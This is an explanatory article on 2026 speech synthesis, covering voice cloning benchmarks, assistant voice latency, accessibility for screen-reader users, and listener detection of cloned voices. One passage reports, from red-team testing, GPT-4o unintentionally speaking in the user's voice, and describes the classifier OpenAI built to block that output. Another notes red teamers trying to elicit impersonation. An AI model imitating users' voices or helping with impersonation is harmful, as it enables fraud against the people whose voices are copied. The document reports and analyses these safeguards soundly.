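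Current systems don't need such pairs. An encoder, often part of a speech recogniser, estimates which speech sounds the person is making at each moment. A decoder much like a TTS system then produces those sounds, using an embedding of the target speaker. The encoder usually passes on the probability of each sound rather than text, because one recognition error in the text would change a whole word. According to King, the method works extremely well if the recogniser is accurate. For languages with little transcribed speech, developers can use an encoder trained on untranscribed recordings, with slightly worse results.

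A system that converts speech as someone talks can use only the sound it has received so far. StreamVC, published in 2024, converts speech this way with a network built like an audio codec.

Pitch and timing are harder to convert because they depend on both the sentence and the speaker. Most systems keep the original length of each sound and shift the pitch into the target's range. If the original speaker's average pitch is 120 hertz and the target's is 180, for example, the program might multiply every pitch value by 1.5. This preserves the original speaker's intonation, which may be nothing like the target's. Some of the original voice can also remain in the output, so the result varies with who is speaking. It is also unclear what should happen when the two people have different accents, and most published work does not address this question.

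### What the systems of 2026 can do

Qwen3-TTS, released in January 2026, can copy a voice from three seconds of speech, as VALL-E could. It was trained on more data, over five million hours of speech in ten languages. A user can supply the voice as an embedding, or as a recording with its transcript for the model to continue. Using an embedding is faster, but continuing a recording better preserves the speaker's prosody.

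Hu and colleagues compared Qwen3-TTS with commercial systems from MiniMax and ElevenLabs, using an automatic measure of similarity. A version of Qwen3-TTS scored highest in each of the ten languages. In English, its four versions scored between 0.775 and 0.829, compared with 0.756 for MiniMax and 0.613 for ElevenLabs' Multilingual v2 model.

In *Beyond the Benchmark*, Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues (2026) independently compared Qwen3-TTS with three other systems on read, emotional, meeting and air-traffic-control speech. The type of speech explained four times as much of the variation in results as the choice of system. Qwen3-TTS did best on intelligibility but trailed on prosody. Automatic measures ranked the systems differently than human listeners did, so a high similarity score does not guarantee that people will prefer the copy.

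In November 2026 the American company Zyphra released ZONOS3-Mini, a much smaller model that anyone can download. *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues, 2026) compares it with newer commercial systems in English, German, Spanish and Chinese. Errors are the percentage of words, or characters in Chinese, that speech recognition software got wrong. Similarity runs from 0 to 100.

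| | Errors, clean read speech | Similarity, clean read speech | Errors, everyday recordings | Similarity, everyday recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs v4 | 2.07 | 82.9 | 2.97 | – |
| Cartesia Sonic 3.6 | 2.49 | 85.0 | 3.30 | 76.4 |
| Inworld TTS 2 | 2.42 | 71.5 | 3.89 | 61.4 |
| ZONOS3-Mini | 2.55 | 83.1 | 5.00 | 77.5 |

ZONOS3-Mini copied voices about as closely as the best commercial systems but made more errors with everyday recordings. In a larger test covering 35 languages, its copies averaged 81.2 for similarity, while real recordings of the same speakers averaged 73.8. The higher score does not mean that the copies sounded more like the speakers than real recordings did, because Zyphra had tuned the model using the same program that later measured its similarity. Zyphra's tests of an earlier version also found that a copy resembles the recording it was made from more than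 it resembles other recordings of that person.

Longer recordings can improve a copy, but only up to a point. *Alania-2* (2026), which describes a Turkish system, reports that similarity rose from 0.56 with five seconds of speech to between 0.64 and 0.67 with 20 to 30 seconds. With a minute of speech, the model got about half the characters wrong, and with two minutes it got 90 per cent wrong. Background noise also made it skip many words.

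Other systems copy voices better from poor recordings. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (2026) reports similarity scores of 76 for noisy recordings, 74 for echoing ones and 77 for distorted, telephone-like ones, compared with 66, 63 and 71 for Qwen3-TTS on the same recordings. Unlike unit selection, these systems often need only a short, imperfect recording, which also makes copied voices useful for fraud.

### Copying a voice on a laptop or phone

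ZONOS3-Mini generates speech at least as fast as it plays on a MacBook Air with Apple's M3 chip and on Google's 2024 Pixel 9 phone. The first sound comes in less than 450 milliseconds on the laptop and less than 800 on the phone. The model has 886 million parameters, the numbers a network learns in training, but uses only about 100 million of them for each step. With most of the parameters rounded to four bits, the whole system takes up 0.66 gigabytes. That is about nine times the size of the neural speech system Apple described in 2021, which had only one voice.

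ZONOS3-Mini's codec also shortens the sequence the model has to predict. It uses 15 frames per second with ten tokens each, or 150 tokens per second, compared with VALL-E's 600. Each token is one of 4,096 possibilities and takes 12 bits, so a second of speech takes 1,800 bits, compared with up to 1,960 on the Speak & Spell. The toy rebuilt speech from those bits with a ten-stage filter, whereas the smaller of ZONOS3-Mini's two decoders has 144 million parameters. The decoder can produce much more detail from a similar number of bits because it has already learned what speech sounds like.

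Apple brought voice banking to the iPhone in September 2023 with Personal Voice, part of iOS 17. Apple designed it for people at risk of losing their speech, who can type a sentence and have the phone say it in their own voice, including during calls. At first, the owner had to read out 150 phrases, about 15 minutes of speech. The phone itself then built the voice, usually overnight while charging. With iOS 26, in September 2025, Apple reduced the number of phrases to ten and said the voice would be ready in less than a minute.

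Samsung had introduced a similar feature in February 2023, but for answering phone calls. Its Bixby assistant could already answer a call by reading out what the owner typed. Bixby Custom Voice Creator, at first available only in Korean, let owners record sentences so that callers would hear a copy of the owner's voice.

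## What is different when the assistant's language model itself speaks?

In a conversational assistant that uses a TTS system, a speech recogniser transcribes what the user said, a language model composes a reply, and the TTS system reads the finished text aloud. In May 2024 OpenAI announced GPT-4o, a language model that takes in speech and produces speech itself. Such a speech-to-speech model can reply faster than a chain of separate models, and it can laugh or respond to the user's tone of voice. During testing, GPT-4o occasionally began speaking in the user's own voice.

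### Where the delay comes from

The typical gap before a reply in human conversation is about 230 milliseconds, according to *WavChat* (2024), a survey of spoken dialogue models. ChatGPT's first voice mode, a chain of three models, took an average of 2.8 seconds to reply with the language model GPT-3.5 and 5.4 seconds with the more capable GPT-4, according to OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024).

In a simple chain, the delays add up. The system first has to detect that the user has finished, usually by waiting for a silence. The recogniser then completes the transcript, the language model writes the reply, and the TTS system produces the first sound. ChatGPT took 2.6 seconds longer with GPT-4, so if everything except the language model took equally long in both versions, GPT-4 itself took at least 2.6 of the 5.4 seconds.

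Better engineering can shorten a chain's delay considerably. For example, the TTS system can start on the first sentence while the language model is still writing the second. Minessale, who runs a company that sells voice software, puts commercial voice agents at 0.8 to 2 seconds per turn in *Latency Is a Sum, Not a Number*. Vendors advertise 60 to 150 milliseconds for the first recognised word and 40 to 80 for the first synthetic sound. Those total at most 230 milliseconds, so most of the delay must come from elsewhere, such as the wait for silence and the language model.

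GPT-4o replied in 320 milliseconds on average and 232 at its fastest. The average is about a ninth of the delay with GPT-3.5 and a seventeenth of that with GPT-4. GPT-4o was also a faster language model, so merging the three models does not explain the whole reduction. OpenAI said it ran twice as fast as its predecessor, GPT-4 Turbo, when developers used it for text.

Moshi, an open model released in 2024 by the French laboratory Kyutai, shows where the delay arises in a single model. Its codec turns each 80 milliseconds of sound into eight audio tokens. As *RetroThinker* (2026) explains, Moshi processes three streams at every step: the user's speech, its own speech, and the text of its own speech. A large network predicts the next piece of text, and a smaller one predicts the eight audio tokens that go with it. Predicting the text first improves Moshi's wording.

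In theory, Moshi's delay is 160 milliseconds. It has to wait 80 milliseconds for each frame of the user's speech to finish before processing it, and it produces the fine detail of its own speech one frame, or another 80 milliseconds, after the broad content. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) reports a delay of 200 milliseconds in practice on one type of graphics processor, so computation and other delays add about 40 milliseconds.

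| | Delay before the reply |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT's original chain, with GPT-4 | 5.4 seconds on average |
| ChatGPT's original chain, with GPT-3.5 | 2.8 seconds on average |
| Commercial voice agents | 0.8 to 2 seconds |
| GPT-4o | 0.32 seconds on average, 0.23 at best |
| Moshi | 0.2 seconds in practice, 0.16 in theory |

The figures are not strictly comparable, because Moshi's is the shortest time in which the user's speech can affect Moshi's speech, while OpenAI's averages cover whole replies.

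A single model can also be slow if it reasons before it answers. GPT-Realtime-2, a later speech-to-speech model from OpenAI, takes 1.12 seconds to produce audio at its lowest reasoning setting and 2.33 seconds at a high one, according to *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders*. Its score on a test of spoken reasoning questions rose from 71.8 per cent at the lowest setting to 96.6 per cent at the high one, so developers still have to compromise between speed and accuracy.

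### What a transcript leaves out

If a user says "I'm fine" while crying, the recogniser in a chain of separate models passes on only the words, so the language model cannot tell that the user is upset. OpenAI wrote that GPT-4 in the original voice mode could not observe tone, background noise or multiple speakers. It also could not laugh, sing or express emotion, because the last model in the chain received only text.

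The chain loses information about the reply as well. A TTS system that receives "I like apples" has to predict which word to stress. A speech-to-speech model generates the sentence itself in response to a spoken question, so it at least has the information needed to stress the right word.

A chain lets a developer check the text of a reply before the user hears any of it, and replace the language model without changing the voice. With GPT-4o, OpenAI had to check the sound as the model produced it.

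Merging the models did not solve the separate problem of interruption. OpenAI acknowledges in *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) that Advanced Voice Mode, the ChatGPT feature based on GPT-4o, still worked in turns. It waited for silence before replying, so it could mistake a short pause or a background noise for the end of a turn and cut in. Uberti and Malkani (2026) explain in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* that a small program called a turn detector had to guess when the user had finished. If it guessed too early, it cut the user off, and if too late, the reply felt slow. For example, a detector that waits for half a second of silence delays every reply by half a second.

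Moshi doesn't take turns with the user. It keeps processing the user's audio stream while it speaks, and it generates silence when it isn't speaking. Engineers call this full-duplex, a telephony term for a line that carries sound both ways at once. The user can interrupt at any moment, and Moshi can respond within a few frames.

### Speaking in the user's voice

OpenAI tested GPT-4o with more than 100 outside "red teamers", people who try to make a system misbehave. Its *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) reports that, on rare occasions, the model unintentionally imitated the user's voice. In one recording, the model suddenly exclaims "No!" and then continues its sentence in a voice similar to the red teamer's.

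A chain can't fail this way because its TTS system receives only text. GPT-4o receives both sides of the conversation as sound. OpenAI sets the model's voice by placing a voice sample in the instructions at the start, much as VALL-E takes its voice from a three-second recording. The model could therefore continue either the sample's voice or the user's, and it presumably continues the user's if it misidentifies whose turn it is.

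The circumstances fit this explanation. OpenAI linked some cases to very short, often inaudible messages from users, which arose during loud background noise, as in a car, or when someone coughed. It added that spoken turns are more often cut short or malformed than typed ones. But OpenAI reported only a correlation and did not publish how often the imitation happened.

OpenAI responded by training the model to imitate replies in the approved voice. It also added a classifier, a separate program that compares the model's speech with the chosen preset voice while the model is talking. If the two do not match, the system blocks the output and ends the conversation. The preset voices came from actors. OpenAI had withdrawn one of the voices, Sky, in May 2024 after a dispute over whom it resembled.

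OpenAI tested the classifier on clips in other preset voices, clips in which the model had copied a voice from the conversation, and recordings of people. It reports that the classifier caught all the wrong voices, a recall of 1.0, both in English and in other languages. Precision, the share of alarms that were justified, was 0.96 in English and 0.95 in other languages, so about one alarm in 25 was false in English and one in 20 in other languages.

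OpenAI's own test found perfect recall only for what the company calls "meaningful" deviations, so the check may have missed smaller changes of voice. The precision figures depend on how many of the test clips contained a wrong voice. Wrong voices are rare in everyday use, so false alarms probably make up a larger share of alarms there than in the test. OpenAI conceded that the check disconnected more conversations than necessary, particularly in languages other than English.

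OpenAI's newer voice models also use only preset voices. The *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) reports that red teamers tried to make the models clone voices and impersonate people, and that the models followed OpenAI's policy without special training. It gives no figures for this.

### ChatGPT's voice in 2026

ChatGPT's voice mode long lagged behind its text models. Until July 2026 it used a model from the GPT-4o era, as Willison (2026) noted. On 8 July OpenAI began replacing it with GPT-Live-1 for paying users and the smaller GPT-Live-1 mini for everyone else. Both are full-duplex, so they can say "mhmm" while the user is talking or stay quiet while the user thinks.

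GPT-Live answers simple questions itself and passes harder ones to a stronger language model, at first GPT-5.5. It can keep talking while it waits. Since September, the stronger model has been GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, depending on the user's plan and choice, according to OpenAI (2026). This handoff brings back part of the chain. OpenAI's servers also convert the continuous conversation into separate written messages for the rest of ChatGPT. If the stronger model works from those messages, it misses the user's tone, as GPT-4 did in 2023.

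The speech comes from OpenAI's servers, and the phone sends and receives a continuous stream of sound. Any interruption in that stream is audible, so the design has to include the network. Opening a connection used to take six round trips between phone and server before sound could flow. Uberti and Malkani's team reduced this to one. If a round trip takes 50 milliseconds, the wait at the start falls from 300 milliseconds to 50. The team also moved the models closer to users, because long distances added delay at several points.

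Uberti and Malkani describe GPT-Live's responses only as "sub-second". Agora, which sells live-audio technology, measured all three of ChatGPT's voice modes. The original chain still took about five seconds per turn. GPT-Live replied only 205 milliseconds sooner than Advanced Voice Mode at the median, but its delay varied about a fifth as much. Agora also tested each mode with 60 false interruptions. Advanced Voice Mode stopped for 22 of them and GPT-Live for one. In exchange, GPT-Live takes longer to stop when the user does interrupt, and it sometimes joins in when people are talking to each other.

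In early December 2026, the two older modes are still available, but OpenAI will retire them on 11 December. Video calls and screen sharing will stay on Advanced Voice Mode until GPT-Live supports them (McNeal, 2026, *OpenAI is sunsetting ChatGPT Advanced and Standard voice next month*). OpenAI says nearly everyone who talks to ChatGPT already uses GPT-Live.

### Gemini Live and Alexa+

Google launched Gemini Live, its spoken conversation feature, on Android phones in August 2024, and later began bringing it to home speakers. In December 2025 Google started moving Gemini Live to Gemini 2.5 Flash Native Audio, which runs on Google's servers. "Native audio" is Google's term for a model that takes in and produces speech directly. Google has since released a newer native audio model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, which matched GPT-Realtime-2's best score on the test of spoken reasoning questions.

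In February 2025, Amazon announced Alexa+, a version of its assistant based on large language models. These models, which include Amazon's Nova and Anthropic's Claude, run on Amazon's servers. A month later, Amazon withdrew an option that had let some Echo speakers process requests without sending recordings to the company.

It is less clear what kind of model produces Alexa+'s speech. In April 2025 Amazon released Nova Sonic, a speech-to-speech model for developers. Rohit Prasad, who then led Amazon's work on general AI, said Alexa+ already used parts of it. Alexa+ could therefore use one model for the whole conversation, or it could still use a separate TTS system to read out the replies.

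### Siri AI

Apple announced Siri AI, a rebuilt version of its assistant, on 8 June 2026 and released it that September as part of iOS 27 and its other new operating systems. Unlike ChatGPT, Siri AI can generate its most expressive speech on the device. Apple (2026) limits these voices to hardware that can run its most powerful on-device model, AFM 3 Core Advanced.

That model has 20 billion parameters, far too many to fit in a phone's working memory, so Apple keeps them in flash storage, where the phone also keeps apps and photos, and loads only the part that a task needs. Speech uses about one billion at a time. Flash storage is too slow to fetch different parameters for every token, so the model selects a set when it receives a request and reselects only occasionally while generating the answer.

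The large model first produces a sequence of coarse audio tokens, then a much smaller system expands each one into several finer tokens and rebuilds the sound from them. *Memory Efficient Audio Synthesis with Decoupled Temporal Depth Diffusion Transformers* (Hwang, Yadla and colleagues, 2026) describes this smaller system. It uses the same small network for every level of detail, whereas Moshi keeps some separate parameters for each level. In the research version, the network also uses the next six coarse tokens, equivalent to 240 milliseconds of speech. This improves the result, but the large model has to produce those tokens before the first sound can play.

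On a device, the second stage takes about 10 milliseconds to produce 160 milliseconds of speech, or 16 times playback speed. The vocoder in Apple's 2021 system ran at 3.3 times playback speed at best. The new figure excludes the large model's processing time, so it does not measure how long Siri takes to answer. The second stage uses 21 megabytes of working memory and 329 megabytes of storage, more than four times as much storage as the whole 2021 system.

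Apple asked people to rate the new voice against its existing TTS system.

| Mean opinion score | Existing TTS | AFM 3 Core Advanced |
|---|---|---|
| General speech | 3.87 | 4.15 |
| Conversational speech | 3.82 | 4.24 |

The improvement was larger for conversational speech, such as a friend's text message read aloud. Apple considers even a tenth of a point highly noticeable. The existing system scored 3.87, lower than the 4.37 that Apple reported for a neural voice in 2021, but the scores come from different tests.

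Apple presents these results as a test of text-to-speech, with examples such as walking directions and group chat messages. It uses the same model for dictation, so the model can take in speech as well as produce it. But Apple does not describe a single model that, like GPT-4o, receives a spoken question and speaks the answer. Siri AI also sends some requests to larger models on servers. It may therefore still be a chain of separate steps, with a language model now converting the text to speech.

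Users can adjust the voice with two five-level sliders, one for pace and one for expressivity, meaning the amount of emotion and emphasis. At first the sliders worked only with two new American voices. In August a test version of iOS 27 extended them to all the American and British voices (Mayo, 2026, *The new iOS 27 beta further expands Siri voice customization options*).

### What older Apple devices use

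Siri AI runs on more devices than its expressive voices do. Apple's list of phones that support Siri AI starts with the iPhone 15 Pro and includes every iPhone 16. At the June announcement, the expressive voices and sliders required an iPhone Air, iPhone 17 Pro or 17 Pro Max. The standard iPhone 17 supports Siri AI but was not on that list. Macs need an M3 chip or later, iPads need an M4 or later, and both need at least 12 gigabytes of memory.

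An iPhone 16 can therefore give Siri AI's answers without its newest voices. It presumably speaks with the TTS system Apple used as the baseline in its listening test, which also runs on the device. The last version Apple described in detail is the neural one from 2021, though Apple may have changed the system since.

Phones older than the iPhone 15 Pro keep the earlier assistant and don't get Siri AI. Apple also said in June that Siri AI would not initially be available on iPhones in the European Union, or on any device in China. In November Apple added Siri AI to the second- and third-generation Apple TV 4K, according to MacRumors' *Siri AI Gains Customizable Voice Expressiveness and Pace*. In December 2026, one person using Siri may hear speech from a language model with 20 billion parameters, while another hears a far smaller system built only to read text aloud.

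## Are the newer voices better for everyone who listens?

King judges that synthetic speech has become steadily more natural over decades and that it was good enough for widespread commercial use long before the latest models. He still calls the recent gain a step change, because listeners may now mistake synthetic speech for a person's. He also considers the newest systems less predictable and less stable than the methods they replaced.

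The most natural voice is not always the easiest to understand. For nearly ten years from 2008, the most natural voices in the annual Blizzard Challenge were made by joining pieces of recorded speech, while the most intelligible were usually the buzzier parametric ones. By 2018 most entries were about equally intelligible, and in 2020 four entries were as intelligible as recordings of a person. This left generative voices little room to make ordinary sentences clearer, so their main improvement is in sounding more natural.

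Listening conditions matter too. In a 2009 study, a simulated telephone line reduced the intelligibility of synthetic speech more than that of natural speech. In a 2010 study, one synthetic voice was easier to understand in noise than a human speaker because it imitated how people change their voices to be heard over noise.

### Skipped and invented words

Current systems make few errors on ordinary sentences. In one comparison in *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS*, speech recognition software got 1.24 per cent of English words wrong for Qwen3-TTS and 2.14 per cent for recordings of people. The synthetic voice may not be clearer to a human listener, though, because background noise in the recordings may also confuse the software. On deliberately difficult Chinese sentences, nine systems got between 5.8 and 8.8 per cent of characters wrong, compared with 0.8 to 1.7 per cent on ordinary ones. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS*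 also reports that pushing the error rate lower in training consistently made speech less natural and expressive.

Average error rates hide the variation between runs. In *Taming Long-form Text-to-Speech*, Wang, Durmuş and colleagues (2026) had the smaller Qwen3-TTS model read transcripts of customer support calls ten times each, with different random draws. The table gives the percentage of words that speech recognition software got wrong.

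| Length of text | Average run | Worst of ten runs | Worst of ten runs, with repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 500 words | 2.7 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| 500 to 1,000 words | 3.5 | 6.5 | 3.9 |
| 1,000 to 1,500 words | 4.2 | 11.2 | 3.3 |
| Over 1,500 words | 16.6 | 35.2 | 3.4 |

The increase comes from skips, in which the model leaves out at least ten words in a row, and hallucinations, in which it produces a passage of at least 20 wrong or extra words. A larger version of the model did worse on the longest texts, with 47.8 per cent of words wrong in the worst runs.

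The repair relies on parts of the network that track which word the model is reading. The software registers a skip if this position jumps over a stretch of text, and a hallucination if it stops advancing for too long. It then returns to where the error began, makes new random draws, and temporarily forces the model to follow the text. The repair also worked for the larger model, but it barely helped a different system, VoxCPM2, with texts over 1,300 words.

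The voice can change as well as the words. When Wang and colleagues gave the model two minutes of a speaker's voice to copy, some runs contained stretches with almost no measurable likeness to that speaker. The researchers listened to these stretches and confirmed that the voice had switched to someone else's or become severely distorted.

Short clips are more reliable but still contain such errors. Baroudi and colleagues used a program that flags clips that last too long for their text. It flagged 2.5 or 4.1 per cent of Qwen3-TTS's clips, depending on how the model received the voice to copy, and 18.5 per cent of those from an older system, XTTS-v2. When two of the researchers checked 100 flagged clips, only 54 contained repeated, skipped or invented words, so the true rates are probably a good deal lower. A single wrong word in the transcript of the reference recording raised the flagged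 share from 1.1 to 14.4 per cent.

King says the standard remedy is to check each result with speech recognition software, although researchers rarely mention doing so. An audiobook publisher can generate a passage several times and keep the best version, but a device that has to answer at once has less time for this.

### Amounts, codes and names

The Qwen team also tested how well six systems read 1,375 difficult Chinese and English items aloud. A language model compared a transcript of each spoken result with a list of acceptable readings. The table gives the percentage of English items that the systems read correctly.

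| Kind of text | Example | Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS | Best of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers, dates and times | 2023-12-01 | 78.2 | 78.7 |
| Money | $4.8M | 82.8 | 77.0 |
| Abbreviations | CRISPR | 59.4 | 63.3 |
| Codes and addresses | V3.2.1 | 61.5 | 47.1 |
| Formulas, units and symbols | ΔG = ΔH − TΔS | 45.1 | 44.1 |
| All | | 65.7 | 60.5 |

The team chose the items for their difficulty and had trained its own system on similar ones, so these figures are not error rates for everyday text. Still, even the best of the six misread about a third of the items. A wrong digit in a price or an address is worse than a slightly unnatural voice, because the listener may not notice the error.

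Better text processing could prevent many of these errors. In 2022 Richard Sproat, who has worked on the problem for years, challenged researchers to prepare text for speech reliably using only neural networks. Networks often read numbers fluently but wrongly, for example by ending 1,234,567 with "five hundred seventy six". Li and Sproat (2026), in *Last Words*, report that a language model has now practically solved the problem for numbers. They invented six languages so that no model could have seen the number words before. They gave Anthropic's Claude a few dozen examples from each language, then asked it to write out 500 other numbers below one million. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, did poorly. Claude Opus 4.8, from May 2026, made no mistakes in four of the languages, and its apparent mistakes in the other two came from faults in the test.

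The test used only written text. A device could run each sentence through such a model before speaking it, but unlike hand-written rules, this would add a delay and usually require an internet connection.

Names are a different problem, because many break the spelling rules and few occur often in recordings. King estimates that even a million hours of speech contains only about a billion sentences, far fewer than text models learn from. A pronunciation dictionary guarantees the right result for every name it lists, but many recent research systems work directly from letters, which leaves developers no obvious way to correct a name the voice gets wrong.

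### Languages and accents

Most large languages now have several good voices. On ordinary sentences in the Qwen team's tests, the best system got 3.5 per cent of words wrong in English, 2.8 in Spanish, 1.6 in Vietnamese and 6.4 in Tagalog. Speech recognition software counted the errors, and it is better at some languages than others, so these figures don't show that Vietnamese voices are better than English ones. Comparing systems within one language is more informative. Error rates ranged from 1.6 to 12.3 per cent in Vietnamese and from 8.7 to 35.7 per cent in French. Three of the eight systems did not support Vietnamese or Tagalog.

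The gaps are larger with harder text. *Complex-Text Robustness Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis for Low-Resource Multilingual Text-to-Speech* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three systems on 240 texts in each of four languages. A sixth of the texts were ordinary short sentences, and the rest contained numbers, names, foreign words, unusual punctuation or long sentences. The table gives the percentage of characters that speech recognition software got wrong when transcribing the speech.

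| | OmniVoice | VoxCPM2 | MMS-TTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thai | 7.1 | 15.0 | 22.0 |
| Vietnamese | 2.1 | 29.4 | 13.8 |
| Swahili | 6.0 | 14.6 | 10.4 |
| Indonesian | 6.9 | 2.7 | 6.5 |

MMS-TTS belongs to a project that covers more than 1,000 languages. OmniVoice, a newer generative system, did better than MMS-TTS in three of the four languages here, but VoxCPM2, also new, did worse than MMS-TTS in Vietnamese and Swahili. VoxCPM2 got only 5 per cent of Vietnamese words wrong in the Qwen team's test with ordinary sentences, so a good score on simple text is a poor guide to how a voice will read harder text, such as a bus timetable. Numbers and dates were the hardest category in Zuo and colleagues' test, where the systems got an average of 23.4 per cent of characters wrong. Some systems also drifted into another language. Software that identifies spoken languages failed to recognise about 16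 per cent of VoxCPM2's Indonesian clips as Indonesian.

There is less evidence on regional accents. King listened to Microsoft's published VALL-E samples and concluded that the model could not reproduce a Scottish accent. He says such failures are likely because a few seconds of speech reveal the physical character of a voice, such as its resonances, better than its accent, and because very few collections of recordings have accent labels. If recordings are labelled only "Spanish", a model has no explicit information about whether a speaker comes from Madrid, where the "c" in "cinco" sounds like English "th", or from Mexico City, where it sounds like "s". It may therefore mix the two accents. A listener from elsewhere might not notice, but a person who wants a copy of their own voice probably would.

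### What screen-reader users need

Few people listen to synthetic speech as much as blind people do. *Text-To-Speech for individuals with vision loss* (Podsiadło and Chahar, 2016) reports that TalkBack, Android's screen reader, accounted for 33 per cent of the requests that Google's TTS handled on the device.

Their study for Google took place in 2014 and 2015, before neural voices. It involved 90 people in England, the United States and Spain who used a screen reader every day, 71 per cent of whom had no sight. In 14 focus groups, the participants said that intelligibility, including at high speed, mattered far more than a natural or likeable voice. Their second concern was the delay before speech began. A delay of a few milliseconds after each keystroke adds up over a working year, and participants said they would notice anything that was not instant.

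Participants also wanted a natural voice, as long as it was not slower or less clear. They accepted a robotic voice for navigating a device or doing office work if it was efficient, but wanted a pleasant, natural one for books and news. New users preferred a natural voice for everything. Experienced users preferred a consistently robotic voice to one that was meant to sound human but sometimes didn't. Generative voices carry this risk because their output varies from run to run.

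Participants also rated 95 candidate voices, but these were recordings of voice actors, so the ratings show preferences among speakers rather than synthesis methods. Participants preferred calm, mature and neutral voices, and only two younger voices made the top 20. Voices with non-standard accents, such as an Irish accent in England, ranked near the bottom. Podsiadło and Chahar also describe the low-ranked voices as highly dramatic, so accent may not have been the reason for their low ranking.

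### How fast can people listen?

Samuel Proulx, who uses a screen reader and writes software for one, says in his blog post *The State of Modern AI Text To Speech Systems* (2026) that blind users often listen at 800 to 900 words per minute or more, compared with 200 to 250 in ordinary speech. At 900 words per minute, each word lasts an average of 67 milliseconds.

Controlled tests have used speeds well below that. In *On the Intelligibility of Fast Synthesized Speech for Individuals with Early-Onset Blindness*, Stent, Syrdal and Mishra (2011) tested 36 people who had become blind before age seven. Participants typed nonsense sentences that synthesizers spoke at 300 to 550 words per minute. Two of the synthesizers used formants and two used unit selection. Accuracy fell as the speed rose, but at 500 words per minute it was still at least 50 per cent for every synthesizer. For the male voice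 of one formant synthesizer, accuracy stayed above 80 per cent at all speeds.

The difference between formant and unit selection voices was not quite statistically significant, so the result is stronger evidence for one particular synthesizer than for the whole method. Practice also mattered, with expert users scoring 83 per cent at 350 words per minute and the others 76. People who already knew a synthesizer lost less accuracy as it sped up. Stent and colleagues did not test neural voices or speeds close to 900 words per minute. Their nonsense sentences are harder to follow than a familiar menu, so some people may well understand everyday screen-reader speech at higher speeds than the test suggests.

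Not all blind users listen at such speeds. In *discussion question about VoiceOver* (Krage, 2026), a thread on the AppleVis forum for blind users of Apple products, about 25 people compared their settings. One reported listening at 900 words per minute on an iPhone, but many of the others preferred moderate speeds. One said that fast speech was tiring because it sounded clipped, and another had slowed the voice down after missing too much and having to go back. People who like to discuss their settings are not a representative sample, but even within this group, preferences differed widely.

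### Why many blind users keep Eloquence

Proulx writes that most blind users in western English-speaking countries prefer Eloquence, a formant synthesizer available on talking Nokia phones in the early 2000s. Its developers last updated it in 2003, but Apple still added it to the iPhone, Mac, Apple Watch and Apple TV, using extra software to run the old program.

Speed is one reason for Eloquence's popularity. A formant synthesizer calculates every sound by rule and can calculate a shorter one just as easily, whereas a neural voice is trained on people speaking at a normal pace. Eloquence is also predictable. One user in the AppleVis thread had relied on it since the 1990s and rarely needed it to repeat or spell a word. When he tried a more natural voice called Nathan, it mispronounced "preorders". He thought he could get used to Nathan's mistakes but saw no reason to.

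Eloquence may not last much longer. It is a 32-bit program with known security flaws that nobody can fix, and NVDA, a free screen reader for Windows, is moving to 64-bit. The main open alternative, eSpeak NG, supports far more languages, but its design dates from 1995 and it has only one or two active maintainers. Proulx says eSpeak NG's developers took the pronunciation rules for many languages from Wikipedia without consulting anyone who spoke them. Speakers of less common languages may therefore have to choose between a fast voice with doubtful pronunciation and a slow, conversational one made for sighted people.

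Proulx looked for a replacement over the winter holiday before his January 2026 post. He chose two small neural systems, Supertonic and Kitten TTS, because they were fast on an ordinary processor, and connected them to a test version of NVDA. Both skipped words, misread numbers, cut off short phrases and ignored punctuation cues. They could not start until they had received a whole chunk of text, and Kitten TTS had to finish generating the sound before playing any of it. Neither let users control pitch and other voice qualities as older synthesizers do, and some people use those controls to hear formatting. Kitten TTS also needed about 103 other software packages, any of which could introduce a security fault into a program with access to the whole computer.

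This was one person's informal trial of two small systems, and he did not count the errors, but the published figures for ZONOS3-Mini support the complaint about speed. On a laptop, the system can take 450 milliseconds to start speaking, long enough for someone listening at 900 words per minute to hear nearly seven words. A person asking a smart speaker about the weather would hardly notice the same delay.

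### Which uses gain?

Apple's listening tests showed that the newer voices are a clear improvement for people who listen at normal speed to ordinary text, such as an assistant's replies, a news article or a message from a friend. People who are losing their speech gain even more, because they can now have a voice like their own made from a few spoken sentences. Developers of audiobooks and recorded announcements also benefit, if they check the result before anyone hears it.

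Blind people also benefit in some of these uses. Participants in Google's study used TTS for books only when there was no audiobook, so a more natural voice gives them better access to the many books that nobody has recorded. One person in the AppleVis thread opens long web pages in Microsoft's Edge browser to hear its natural voices, then goes back to the screen reader's voice for everything else.

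An immediate and consistent voice is still more useful than a human-sounding one for fast navigation, typing and proofreading. It is also more useful for reading out account numbers, doses or addresses, unless a reliable front-end has first turned them into words. Proulx estimates that modernising the synthesizers that experienced blind users prefer would cost at least several million dollars, and he expects that he will eventually have to settle for voices that are "good enough".

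## How well do copied voices deceive, and how much fraud do they cause?

Researchers test separately whether a copied voice sounds human and whether it sounds like a particular person. Sounding human is enough for a caller who poses as a bank clerk, because the victim has never heard the real clerk, but a caller who poses as the victim's daughter must also sound like her. In experiments, clones made with commercial tools sound about as human as real recordings, and most listeners think the clone and the real speaker are the same person. However, the listeners rarely knew the speakers. Official fraud figures give only a vague idea of how often criminals use copied voices.

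### Does it sound human?

Mai, Bray and colleagues (2023), in *Warning*, tested 529 people with one woman's voice in English and another's in Mandarin, using VITS, an open TTS model older than most of today's cloning tools. Listeners who heard one clip at a time correctly identified 73 per cent of the synthetic clips and 68 per cent of the real ones, where chance is 50. When listeners heard both versions of the same sentence, they picked out the synthetic one 86 per cent of the time, but someone answering the phone has no real version to compare.

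Listeners did worse with clones from ElevenLabs, which sells voice cloning from $5 a month. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned the voices of 220 Americans, using two recorded answers from each. They played single clips to 300 people, who correctly identified 61 per cent of the clones as fake and 67 per cent of the real voices as real.

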